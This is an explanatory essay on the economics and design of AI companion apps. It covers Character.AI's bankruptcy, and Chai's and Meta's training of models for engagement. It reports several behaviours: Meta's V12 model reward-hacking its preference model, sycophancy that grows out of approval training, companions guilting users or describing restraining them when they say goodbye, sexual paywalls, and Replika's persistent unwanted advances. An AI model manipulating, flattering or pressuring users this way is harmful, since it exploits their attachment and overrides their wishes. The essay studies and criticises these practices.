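Character.AI never made enough money to pay for its computing. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing the news site 404 Media, reports that the company spent $13.8 million a month on compute in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while monthly revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million. The figures come from a sworn declaration by its chief executive, Colin Adams. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, and Adams blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

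The company had about 20 million monthly users in 2025, so compute cost about 50 cents per user per month, while revenue was at most 27 cents. The actual gap that year was wider because revenue didn't peak until August 2026. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reports that the company was earning about $30 million a year in mid-2025, which is roughly 13 cents per user per month.

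By 2026 both compute spending and the number of users had changed. Character.ai spent $56.1 million on compute from January to August, or about $7 million a month. The declaration puts monthly users at about 12 million (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*).

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per month | $10 million | $7 million (average to August) |
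| Monthly users | 20 million | 12 million |
| Compute per user | 50 cents | 58 cents |
| Revenue per user | at most 27 cents | 44 cents (August) |

The 2026 column is less certain. A complaint filed in January by the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) still put monthly users at more than 20 million, and Rijo notes that the declaration gives no date for its figure. The company began barring under-18s from open-ended chat in late 2025, which may explain much of the fall. The compute figures may include training and experiments as well as replies to users, so they are an upper limit on what the replies cost.

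A billion queries a day is about 30 billion a month, so $7 million works out at roughly 0.02 cents per query, a tenth of the price of Doyle's rented reply before any discount. But the 12 million monthly users average more than 80 queries a day each. Some of those are probably regenerated replies or safety checks, and the rest is still a lot of conversation, mostly from people who pay nothing.

Character.AI saved money by moving to cheaper GPUs, cutting staff and no longer building its own models. DigitalOcean, a supplier, claims in a press release that its platform doubled the number of replies Character.AI could get from its hardware and improved cost efficiency by 50%. Character.AI's spending on compute fell by about half between 2024 and 2026, but some of that drop must be due to the loss of users.

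*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month as of August 2026. That was more than it spent on compute, so it would have lost money even if generating replies had cost nothing. Salaries and benefits took about $2.5 million a month, and the company also had lawsuits and marketing to pay for. By the company's own account, Koebler reports, the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. Koebler argues that the case bears out what critics have long said about the whole industry, but the figures support a narrower conclusion, that compute alone does not explain this company's losses.

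Demand for companions was still growing. Companion apps took in $150 million on mobile phones in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure three years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). A service with smaller models, fewer staff or a higher price might do better than Character.AI, but revenue alone doesn't show whether Chai or Talkie makes a profit.

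Character.AI also lost employees to a larger company for a second time. In the weeks around the filing, 66 of its 86 employees accepted jobs at Disney, according to court papers cited in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026). Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. In December 2026, the company announced a winning bid of just over $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

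### How each way of charging rewards longer use

Companion services earn money from subscriptions, adverts and in-app purchases, and Character.AI eventually adopted all three. In August 2026 it took in $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from adverts.

Character.AI depends on keeping frequent users subscribed, even though they cost more to serve. It charges $9.99 a month however much a subscriber chats, and at 0.2 cents a reply, 5,000 replies in a month would use up the whole fee. Subscribers who rarely open the app are the most profitable while they pay, but they tend to cancel. People who chat every day have the most reason to pay for voice calls or a better memory. If everyone paid the full price, $2.8 million in monthly fees would mean about 280,000 subscribers, or 2% of 12 million users. The company therefore has to turn a small group of devoted users into subscribers and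 keep them for as long as it can.

Longer chats can bring in more advertising revenue because they have room for more adverts. If an advertiser pays $2 per thousand views, or 0.2 cents per view, one view covers about eight queries at Character.AI's average cost. A user who sees more than one advert per eight queries is profitable, and becomes more so with every extra hour, while a user who sees fewer adds to the loss. Character.AI's monthly advertising revenue rose from about $0.5 million in July 2025, the first full month, to $2.5 million 13 months later.

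The company had plenty of users' time to sell to advertisers. The declaration says active users spend about 120 minutes a day on the service. In 2025, Anand put the average at 80 minutes. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* compares that with 95 for TikTok and 70 for Instagram. The increase may have come from casual users leaving or from a change in how the company calculates the average, so it doesn't prove that adverts led the company to lengthen chats.

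In-app purchases, which Character.AI added in early 2026, can bring in much more from a few people than a flat fee can. Companion apps sell extra messages, pictures and gifts for the character. If Sam runs out of free messages halfway through a conversation about Priya, Sam will want Doyle's next reply more than on a quiet evening, and the app can offer to sell it right then. Charging by the message also removes the main financial reason to limit use, because each extra reply brings in more than it costs.

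## How are companion models tuned to keep people talking?

A company that earns more from longer chats can tune its model to produce them. It usually does this with a reward model, a second model that scores replies, often by how likely they are to please users or keep them chatting. The company uses the scores to choose between possible replies or to train the chat model. Chai and Meta have published detailed accounts of doing this.

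### Chai learns from when people stop

Chai's researchers were the first to publish on this kind of tuning. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with a version of the GPT-J model fine-tuned on novels, because training on ordinary conversations had made the replies bland.

The researchers' main measure of engagement was mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends in a conversation. A very long conversation can distort this average. Half of Chai's conversations had ten messages or fewer, but one in a thousand had more than 5,000. The researchers therefore counted only conversations of up to 100 messages, which leaves out the heaviest use.

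The researchers labeled replies by what users did next, because paying people to rate millions of them would be slow and expensive. A reply counts as engaging if at least K user messages follow it. For example, if K is 2 and Sam sends Doyle ten messages, each of which Doyle answers, Doyle's eighth reply counts as engaging because Sam wrote twice more, but the ninth and tenth don't. In Chai's tests, a K of 2 worked better than 1, and higher values didn't help.

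A small model learned from millions of replies labelled this way to estimate how likely a new reply was to be engaging, given the recent conversation. The labels are crude, since Sam may have stopped chatting because dinner was ready. Much of that noise averages out over millions of chats, but the bias against replies that end a chat remains. If Doyle wishes Sam good night and Sam puts the phone down, Doyle's reply always counts as a failure.

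Chai used the scores for best-of-N selection, with N set to 4. The chat model writes four candidate replies, the reward model scores them, and the software sends the highest-scoring one. Here is how that might work, with invented scores, when Sam writes "I had a bad day at work".

| Doyle's candidate replies | Score |
|---|---|
| That's a shame. | 0.41 |
| A bad day ashore still beats a good day in the bilges. | 0.58 |
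| Priya again, is it? What did she do this time? | 0.83 |
| Get some sleep. It'll look better tomorrow. | 0.22 |

Sam sees only the question about Priya, which invites an answer. The advice to sleep would probably have ended the chat. Selection can have a large effect on what users see, even though the chat model hasn't changed. If one in five of Doyle's replies is especially hard to leave unanswered, and the reward model always scores those highest, Sam gets such a reply 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴) instead of 20%.

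Generating 16 candidate replies instead of 4 lengthened conversations by roughly a further 14%, but it costs more and takes longer. An extra second of waiting shortened conversations by 3%, so the researchers stayed with four.

The paper's main result is that conversations became up to 70% longer. With four candidates, the largest increase for Chai's own model was about 51%. Adding the gain from 16 candidates would bring that to roughly 70%, which may be how the researchers got the figure.

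They also measured retention, the share of new users still using the app 30 days later, and compared reward models that predicted different things. The table shows the change in retention relative to having no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
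| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

A 30% improvement in retention would, for example, raise the number of new users who return on day 30 from 100 to 130 per 1,000. The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Asking for a different reply is a way of complaining about the first, so avoiding bad replies seems to do more to bring people back than prolonging each chat.

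Chai Research's web page *Applied Research* lists reward models and this kind of selection among the company's methods. According to the page, only better AI raises "metrics such as monetization and engagement".

### One cycle at Meta

Meta went further and repeatedly retrained its chat model on conversations with its users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight by March 2025. All were based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Meta made each new version as follows.

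Meta samples recent conversations, filters out those with privacy or safety problems, and removes near-duplicates. It limits each character to 3% of the sample so that the model doesn't learn mostly from a few popular ones. At least 10% of the sample is first turns, because first impressions affect whether people stay.

Trained annotators read a character's description and the conversation so far, then choose the more engaging of two replies. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies. In separate sessions, they chat with characters and mildly provoke them to see whether the characters break their instructions.

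**Preference model.** A reward model learns to give higher scores to the replies that annotators chose. The difference between two scores gives the probability that an annotator would prefer the first reply:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

If two of Doyle's replies score 2 and 1, the model predicts that annotators would choose the first 73% of the time. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%.

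User-signal models are smaller models that predict how users will react to a reply. One estimates the chance that the user writes again within ten minutes. Others predict whether the user will give a thumbs-up, a heart, a thumbs-down or written feedback. Meta found only the ten-minute and thumbs-up predictions reliable enough to use.

**Fine-tuning.** For each sampled conversation, Meta generates several replies and ranks them, partly using the ten-minute and thumbs-up predictions. It keeps the highest-scoring reply if the score passes a threshold. Chai selects replies in a similar way, but Meta uses the selected replies as training examples. Meta also trains on a small set of paired good and bad replies to fix urgent safety and style problems.

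In **reinforcement learning**, the chat model writes new replies to saved conversations, and the preference model scores them. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and penalizes the chat model if it moves too far from its earlier versions. Meta kept the user-signal models out of this step because the chat model could too easily exploit their mistakes.

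In an A/B test, a randomly chosen group of users gets the new version for seven days while another group keeps the old one. Each group usually receives 10% of the traffic.

Conversations with the new version then become training data for the next cycle. In one test, reinforcement learning on conversations from the latest model instead of older ones increased use of the characters by 10.6%.

### Breadth, depth and the failure of V12

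Meta judged each version by its engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is the average share of days on which people in the test group used the characters, including those who never used them. Depth is the average total use, such as messages sent, among people who used the characters at least once.

| Person | Active days out of 7 | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 140 |
| Ben | 3 | 30 |
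| Cleo | 2 | 10 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 |

Breadth is 12 active days out of a possible 28, or 43%. Depth is 180 messages divided by three people, or 60. If Cleo had never opened the app, breadth would fall to 36% but depth would rise to 85. Depth can therefore rise just because light users leave, so it means little without breadth.

Both measures rose in six of the eight public releases. The table shows four consecutive versions. Each win rate is the share of cases in which the preference model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. The first win rate is for users' conversations, and the second is for conversations from Meta's internal testing.

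| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users | Win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V11 (October 2024) | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 (November 2024) | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 (January 2025) | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 (February 2025) | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |

V12 had the highest win rate of any version on users' conversations, but actual users sent fewer messages. It had learned to write replies that scored well without being more engaging, which researchers call over-optimisation, or reward hacking. A reward model only approximates what people want, and it is least reliable on replies unlike those it was trained on. The harder a company trains for high scores, the more likely the chat model is to produce replies that the reward model overrates.

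One of Meta's preference models, trained on data up to mid-November 2024, agreed with annotators on only 55% of the live-chat comparisons in the December batch, when guessing would have matched 50%. People's choices vary and the conversations keep changing, so Meta has to keep retraining the preference model too.

After V12, Meta decided to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%. Nie and colleagues write that V13 to V15 followed this rule and that engagement recovered. But in their own results, V14, one of the most successful versions, had a win rate of 68.1% on users' conversations. The gap between the two win rates, which was 27 points for V12 and 11 for V14, looks like a better warning sign. Meta also watches for such gaps, though one failure is little evidence for either rule.

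Some of the changes helped users. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8, according to an AI judge. On a broader set of conversations, it fell from about 27% to 16% across all versions. A character like Doyle would stay gruff more reliably. The improvement came partly from annotators who labelled violations and rewrote the replies, so it wasn't just a side effect of training for engagement.

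Other changes are harder to judge. Replies with a positive tone rose from 47% in V1 to 63% in V8. Meta also taught the model to send unrequested pictures when it predicted they would enrich the conversation, and found that this helped bring people back on more days.

Nie and colleagues describe the service as supporting entertainment, social connection and wellbeing. They tested whether training had made the model worse at maths and coding, and whether its replies were safe, but they report no measure of users' wellbeing, such as whether users felt better or lonelier, slept less, or regretted the time they had spent. A 19% rise in depth could come from people having more fun or from people staying up too late, and Meta's measures would be the same in either case.

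### How approval turns into flattery

Training for approval can also produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of the truth or their interests. In Meta's data, users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are common, so a model that predicted thumbs-ups learned to favour flattering replies. This was one reason Meta kept such predictions out of reinforcement learning.

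*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses mathematically how training on human preferences can make a model more sycophantic. This happens when agreeable replies are more common among the model's high-scoring replies than among its replies overall. Suppose Sam writes, "Priya scheduled the meeting for my day off. She's trying to get me fired." If 30% of the replies Doyle might give agree with Sam's theory, but 60% of the highest-scoring ones do, then training towards high scores pushes the share up from 30% towards 60%. A slight preference for agreement among the people whose choices trained the reward model is enough to cause this, even if no developer wants a sycophantic model.

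Agreeing with a feeling is different from agreeing with a belief. Doyle can tell Sam that the day sounds horrible without knowing anything about Priya's motives. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for optimising models for wellbeing, warns that labels which reward affirmation teach models to confuse the two. Trained on such labels, Doyle may tell Sam that Priya is definitely plotting something.

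An experiment suggests that warmth, which most companion products try to provide, makes sycophancy worse. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) trained models to write warmer replies and then asked them factual questions. The warm models' error rate was 7.6 percentage points higher than that of the originals. The increase was 11.0 points when the question included a mistaken belief of the user's, so warmth also made the models more likely to go along with the user. The experiment trained for warmth directly, not for engagement, so its results don't show how sycophantic Chai's or Meta's models became.

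The same problem occurs in personal advice. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews research in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical.

Some tests may exaggerate sycophancy, however. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, examined replies to people who had asked for moral advice. The replies that counted as more sycophantic also showed more receptiveness, a way of acknowledging another person's view that improves conversations between people who disagree. Doyle might say, "I can see why that stung. Did she know it was your day off?" A test that penalises validation could mark this reply down, even though the reply gently questions Sam's theory. The objection is a good one against tests that judge tone, but it is weaker against the warmth experiment, which counted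 wrong answers.

### What companions say when users leave

A goodbye is a useful moment to study because the user has clearly decided to stop. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, 11% to 23% included a farewell, and the share exceeded half among some of the longest conversations.

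The researchers then audited six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and said it was leaving. Two of the researchers read 200 responses from each app and classified those that pressed the user to stay.

| App | Manipulative responses to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
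| Flourish | 0% |

The average is 37.4% without Flourish, a wellness app that the researchers included for contrast, and about 31% with it. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas calls the figure "much, much larger than any of us had anticipated".

The category is broad. About a third of the flagged responses suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a friend might also say. Others implied that leaving would hurt the companion, demanded an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. In 13% of the flagged responses, or about one in twenty of all responses from the five apps, the companion described physically restraining the user or refused to let them leave.

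De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether training, prompts or something else produces these farewells. Training for engagement may contribute, since labels like Chai's mark every reply that ends a conversation as a failure. But Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps, though its methods may have changed since 2023. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a chatbot playing a jealous boyfriend who grabs the user's arm may just be following its character card. That can't explain the farewells on Replika, where users don't choose from a catalogue of such characters.

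One experiment tested whether the farewells keep people talking. In it, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six messages, chosen at random, and participants could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's answer | Further messages from the participant | Further time |
|---|---|---|
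| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Grabs the participant's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

All five hooks kept people longer. The best-known result is that people sent up to 14 times more messages, but this compares 3.60 messages with a baseline of almost zero. People stayed about 80 seconds longer when promised "one more thing", and many just asked what it was.

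The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which participants kept writing. They found that 75% of these participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, as they might to a person. Some reassured Jessie before leaving. Others were annoyed, and one asked, "Are you threatening me?"

The participants were paid, had no attachment to Jessie, and were told when to say goodbye. People who have had the same companion for two years might find a plea to stay much harder to ignore, as *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) predicts. When a companion acts distressed, leaving means both giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need help. Nobody has yet tested this prediction on long-term users. A follow-up to the Jessie experiment found no difference between people who had chatted for five minutes and those who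 had chatted for fifteen, but neither is long enough to form much of a bond.

Clingy farewells can also drive customers away. In another experiment, 1,137 adults read one of the farewells and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 74 for the grabbed arm and 70 for "I exist solely for you", compared with 46 for a neutral goodbye. The most effective hook, "one more thing", put people off least, with an average of 43, no worse than neutral. A company that keeps whatever does well in A/B tests could therefore end up with subtle hooks like this one without intending to manipulate anyone.

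### Notifications and paywalled intimacy

After the user leaves, the app can try to start another conversation by sending a notification in the character's voice, such as "Quiet on the ferry tonight. How did it go with Priya?" If Sam replies on a day Sam would otherwise have skipped the app, engagement breadth goes up. A reminder Sam asked for is a convenience, but a message in which Doyle pretends to be lonely works more like the pleas above. There is little public evidence on how notifications affect companion users. Chai's and Meta's papers don't test notifications, and the farewell audit covered only replies inside the chat.

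Companies can also charge for closeness, and users can become attached before they learn the price. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, reports that a recent classification of manipulative chatbot designs includes "coercive monetization" alongside emotional manipulation. In 2023, Replika offered an "empathetic friend" for free and charged for extras. When a journalist for UnHerd (2023) tried it, the new companion, Kai, offered selfies within five minutes of the first hello. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, criticise companion apps for turning intimacy into a commodity. In the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Companions Trap Users Through Addictive Design*, the legal scholar Claire Boine discusses how products that are free to start can foster dependency.

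A limit on free messages can have a similar effect. In 2022, Chai's free users could send 70 messages a day. Irvine and colleagues found a spike in conversations of exactly that length, because many people used the whole allowance in one conversation. Chai's reward model made conversations longer, so it probably also led more free users to reach the limit. They don't report how many of these users subscribed.

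### Does longer use mean that people enjoy it?

Companies that tune for engagement generally assume that people stay because they like the product. Irvine and colleagues reason that users who find the replies captivating will talk longer and come back more often. Nie and colleagues treat a message within ten minutes as a sign of "engaging and satisfactory content".

Some evidence suggests that users talk longer because they like the replies. When Chai's reward models lengthened conversations, users also asked for about 8% fewer replacement replies, and more of them were still using the app a month later. Holding people's attention is also not necessarily manipulative, since few people would say that of a novel that keeps readers up late.

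But engagement can rise without an increase in enjoyment. In their follow-up experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,160 adults how they had felt right after Jessie answered their goodbye. Those who heard that Jessie had "one more thing" to say sent far more messages than those who got a friendly goodbye. They also reported more curiosity, averaging about 68 out of 100 compared with 51, but both groups rated their expected enjoyment of continuing at about 57. This result applies to one kind of message at one moment, and a funnier or more attentive companion might well increase both engagement and enjoyment.

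In Chai's retention results, the model that prolonged chats the most was the least successful at bringing people back, which is a further reason not to treat long conversations as a sign of satisfaction. Retention is a better measure, but it doesn't distinguish people who return every day because they enjoy the company from those who have come to depend on it and find it hard to stop.

Companies could learn more by asking users whether they were glad they had spent the time chatting. Meta already assigns users to different models at random, so it could ask people in each group a week later. If a new version raised engagement but not the share who said yes, the company would know that the extra use was not coming from enjoyment.

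## Why do many companion services turn sexual?

Most of the Character.AI conversations that researchers have examined involve romance, and some become explicit. The explicit share is uncertain because most studies count romance and sex together. It also depends on whether researchers look at the published characters or at what users ask those characters for.

### How common it is

The largest study of published characters is *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* by Lee and Joseph (2026). It covers 2,135,118 English greetings, the opening messages that creators write. Lee and Joseph looked for fandoms (the fictional worlds or celebrities that characters come from), recurring plots, and the role each greeting gives the user. They did not sort the greetings by sexual content, so their study can't show how much of the site is sexual.

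Software picked out the names in each greeting and grouped those that often appear together, and language models matched the groups to fandoms. The share of greetings that involve a fandom is 25.5% by a strict count and 53.8% by a loose one. Lee and Joseph found plots by hiding the names and grouping greetings with similar wording. Five of the 15 most-used plots are openly romantic, including school crushes, mafia romances and arranged marriages. Human checkers agreed with the software's choice of plot only 69% of the time, so the ranking is rough.

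Greetings also tend to cast the user as the weaker party. Two annotators rated 300 greetings each and judged the user less powerful than the other characters in 42.8% of their answers and more powerful in 16.8%.

*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) classified a smaller set of Character.AI characters by their relationship with the user. It counted a character as intimate if its description set up a romance or hinted at one, for example with a secret crush.

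The closest evidence on real conversations comes from chat logs that Character.AI users donated to Stanford researchers. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), which shares its title with Elon University's survey, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used language models to label the topics of each session. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh's *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) studies WildChat, a public collection of chats that people shared in return for free access to OpenAI's models. *State of AI* (2026) analyses traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers and hobbyists reach many companies' models, and *Me and My Bot* (2026) examines companion users' Reddit posts.

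| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kieserman and colleagues | 1,468 most popular Character.AI characters | 63% intimate |
| Kieserman and colleagues | 1,000 random Character.AI characters | 51% intimate |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4,664 Character.AI sessions from 237 adults | 68% include romantic or intimate role-play |
| Gupta and colleagues | 573,453 English conversations with OpenAI's models | 10% sexually explicit |
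| *State of AI* | Role-play text on OpenRouter | 15.4% adult |
| *Me and My Bot* | Reddit posts about relationships with companions | under 8% mainly about sexual role-play |

The first three results include a lot of romance that never becomes sexual. Even the violent characters in Kieserman and colleagues' sample rarely have graphic descriptions, and a description only establishes the starting situation for a chat. The donated logs record the chats themselves, but people with very explicit chats may have been less willing to donate them.

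The WildChat figure of 10% is probably a little low. In a check on 300 conversations, the classifier caught 69% of the explicit ones, and 84% of those it flagged were explicit. Correcting for both errors gives about 12% (10% × 0.84 ÷ 0.69). The share of users who had explicit conversations is likely to be much smaller. Nine in ten explicit conversations were requests for fiction, and 2% of the users who asked for any kind of fiction produced more than 80% of all the fiction conversations.

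On Reddit, companionship and romance each accounted for about six times as many posts as sexual role-play. These counts may understate sexual use, because some communities ban explicit posts and people who role-play sexually may prefer not to discuss it with strangers.

Romance therefore accounts for most use of Character.AI. Explicit content makes up about a tenth of WildChat conversations and about 15% of the role-play text on OpenRouter, where role-play is only one of many uses. Neither WildChat nor OpenRouter is a companion product, and an adult companion service would presumably have a much higher share.

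### Demand, and who pays for it

Many users want sexual content. On Reddit, Kieserman and colleagues found some complaints that characters were too sexual, but far more that they weren't sexual enough. Some people wanted to explore a particular interest in private, and others wanted affection they had never had from a partner. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) classified 42 remarks about role-play on a forum for people who run open-weight models themselves, and found that 24 defended it. One woman preferred erotic role-play to pornography, which she found "too male gazey" and short on emotion. People who post on such forums are unusually keen users, so these counts don't show how common the demand is among everyone else.

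Some users will also pay for sexual content. For a time, Replika limited romantic relationships and erotic role-play to subscribers, who paid about $70 a year. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) analysed 800 complaints about sexual behaviour by Replika and classified 93 of them as "seductive marketing", in which the app used sexual teasers to sell. Like a message limit in the middle of a good conversation, a paywall in the middle of a flirtation is effective because it stops users when they want to continue.

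Money can also discourage sexual content. Apple bars overtly sexual apps from its store, card companies treat adult sites as high-risk customers, and many advertisers avoid them. A service funded by web subscriptions can be explicit, but one that needs app stores and adverts, as Character.AI does, has a reason to keep its characters no more than suggestive.

### Models that rarely refuse, and rivals that don't either

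A company that rents a model has to follow the provider's content rules, as Project December learned when OpenAI ended its access. Open-weight models removed that obstacle. Role-play makes up about 52% of the text that open-weight models process on OpenRouter, and *State of AI* attributes this partly to their lighter content filters. Open-weight models' share of all role-play traffic there rose from about 30% in May 2025 to 58% by late November. They are also cheap and easy to customise, so the shift doesn't prove that people were mainly trying to avoid refusals.

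Anyone can build on these models, so a strict service always has permissive competitors. JanitorAI, SpicyChat and CrushOn.AI offer catalogues of user-made characters much like Character.AI's. Kieserman and colleagues warn that tight restrictions may send users to less regulated sites like these. They base the warning on users' complaints and did not track where users went, but companies seem to take the risk seriously. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users protested and the company reversed the decision.

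### Training that rewards playing along

Reward models also push companions toward sexual replies, even if nobody intends it. If a user flirts with Doyle, a reply that flirts back is more likely to keep the chat going than one about the tide tables, so training for engagement favours it. Sycophancy has the same effect, because turning a user down is a form of disagreement.

The language model was also trained on a great deal of romance and fan fiction, in which small signs of attraction usually lead to romance, so a romantic reply is often a likely one. One Reddit user wanted a character who would fall in love slowly, but she proposed marriage after a single compliment.

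This account follows from how the training works. Measuring how much engagement training increases sexual content would require an experiment, such as comparing the same characters before and after that training.

### How the companies' rules differ

Character.AI permits romance but bans explicit sexual content. A keyword filter checks what creators type, and another checks the characters' replies, sometimes cutting one off halfway. The company has tightened its filters over the past few years, presumably because so many of its users were minors, and one user complained that the filters now blocked cuddles and kisses. Enforcement was inconsistent. Other users posted explicit conversations, and Kieserman and colleagues reported a character described on the site as a "pedophile", which was still there several months later.

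The adult services allow explicit role-play between adult characters and ban sexual content about minors. In many places, users can get access simply by declaring they are over 18.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built a sexual companion itself. In July 2025 it added Ani, an animated young woman, to its Grok app. Her persona prompt, which soon became public, told the model to act as a jealous girlfriend in a codependent relationship with the user. Chatting raised the user's relationship level, and higher levels unlocked a sexual mode, so the design rewarded longer use directly. Apple's store rated the app as suitable for 12-year-olds at the time.

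Meta's rules caused the greatest outcry. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal document that set out what Meta's chatbots could write. It allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children but prohibited describing sexual acts to a child during role-play. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document. Meta confirmed it was genuine, called the examples of such conversations mistaken, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. In January 2026 the company suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version with parental controls.

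Explicit chats on Character.AI broke the company's rules, and poor filtering can explain them. But Meta's employees considered romantic chat with children and wrote that it was acceptable.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults that December. After several delays, the plan had no launch date in September 2026, and existing restrictions still applied to requests for erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper.

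OpenAI's rules for teenagers are stricter. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version for users OpenAI identifies as under 18 rules out romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings. The children's media group Common Sense Media tested this version two months after its launch and found that its guardrails weren't working as promised, according to *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026).

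### Advances that users did not want

Adults who want a friend can get romantic or sexual advances from a companion chatbot instead. Namvarpour and colleagues collected 154,315 English reviews of Replika from Google's app store, written between 2017 and 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews and kept the 35,105 with a negative tone. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment, and the researchers confirmed 800 by hand.

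| Complaint | Share of the 800 reviews |
|---|---|
| Replika persisted in its behaviour | 22.1% |
| It sent or requested unwanted photos | 13.2% |
| It used sexual content to sell | 11.6% |
| Safety measures failed, despite the user's efforts | 10.6% |
| The behaviour began early | 9.9% |

The 800 complaints are about 2.3% of the negative reviews. This figure doesn't measure how many users were harassed, because most users never write a review and the researchers did not check for complaints that GPT-3.5 had missed. Some reviewers said the harassment continued even though they had set their Replika to be a friend or told it to stop.

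The way these products work suggests several possible reasons. A request to stop eventually drops out of the context window like any other message, unless the software saves it. Arguing about sexual messages also keeps the subject in the recent chat, so the model may continue it. A reward model, meanwhile, learns from users in general. Suppose 60% of people answer a flirtatious line and 50% answer a neutral one. The reward model will score the flirtatious line higher for everybody, even users who hate flirting, until something in the conversation shows that they do.

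Users reported disgust and distress at the advances, and some had downloaded the app for emotional support. Some people may still object to the word harassment, because a companion has no intentions. On Character.AI, people described flirtation interrupting stories about parents and children. A setting that reliably kept romance off would fix much of this while leaving it available to users who want it.

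### Children and real people

Sexual chat with a minor is a different problem, because the user's wish for it doesn't make it acceptable. Character.AI allowed users as young as 13 to use open-ended chat until late 2025, when it closed the feature to under-18s. So when Kieserman and colleagues collected their data, a 13-year-old could use a site where 63% of the most popular characters set up an intimate relationship. Several families have sued over their children's use of the site.

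A character can also be a child, whatever the user's age. Only 23% of the 1,468 popular characters in the sample had a stated age, and 21% of those descriptions included someone aged 13 to 17. That is about 72 descriptions, or one in twenty of the whole sample. Many of these may just be classmates in a school story, but some descriptions set up intimacy between an adult and a minor. The true number is probably higher, since most descriptions give no age and a fifth of the popular ones take place in schools or other educational settings.

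Characters based on real people raise a question of consent. K-pop singers, celebrities and athletes accounted for 2.2 billion interactions in Lee and Joseph's data, about a tenth of all interactions with fandom characters. Much of that is harmless, and fans wrote stories about real people long before chatbots. But a chatbot answers as the person, in private and at any length, and the person cannot know what it writes. In August 2025 Reuters found flirtatious chatbots on Meta's platforms that imitated famous singers and actors without their permission, including some made by a Meta employee.

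### Leaks of intimate chats

Companion services store users' messages and personal facts so that characters can remember them. On a sexual service, that produces a detailed record of each user's fantasies, often held by a very small company.

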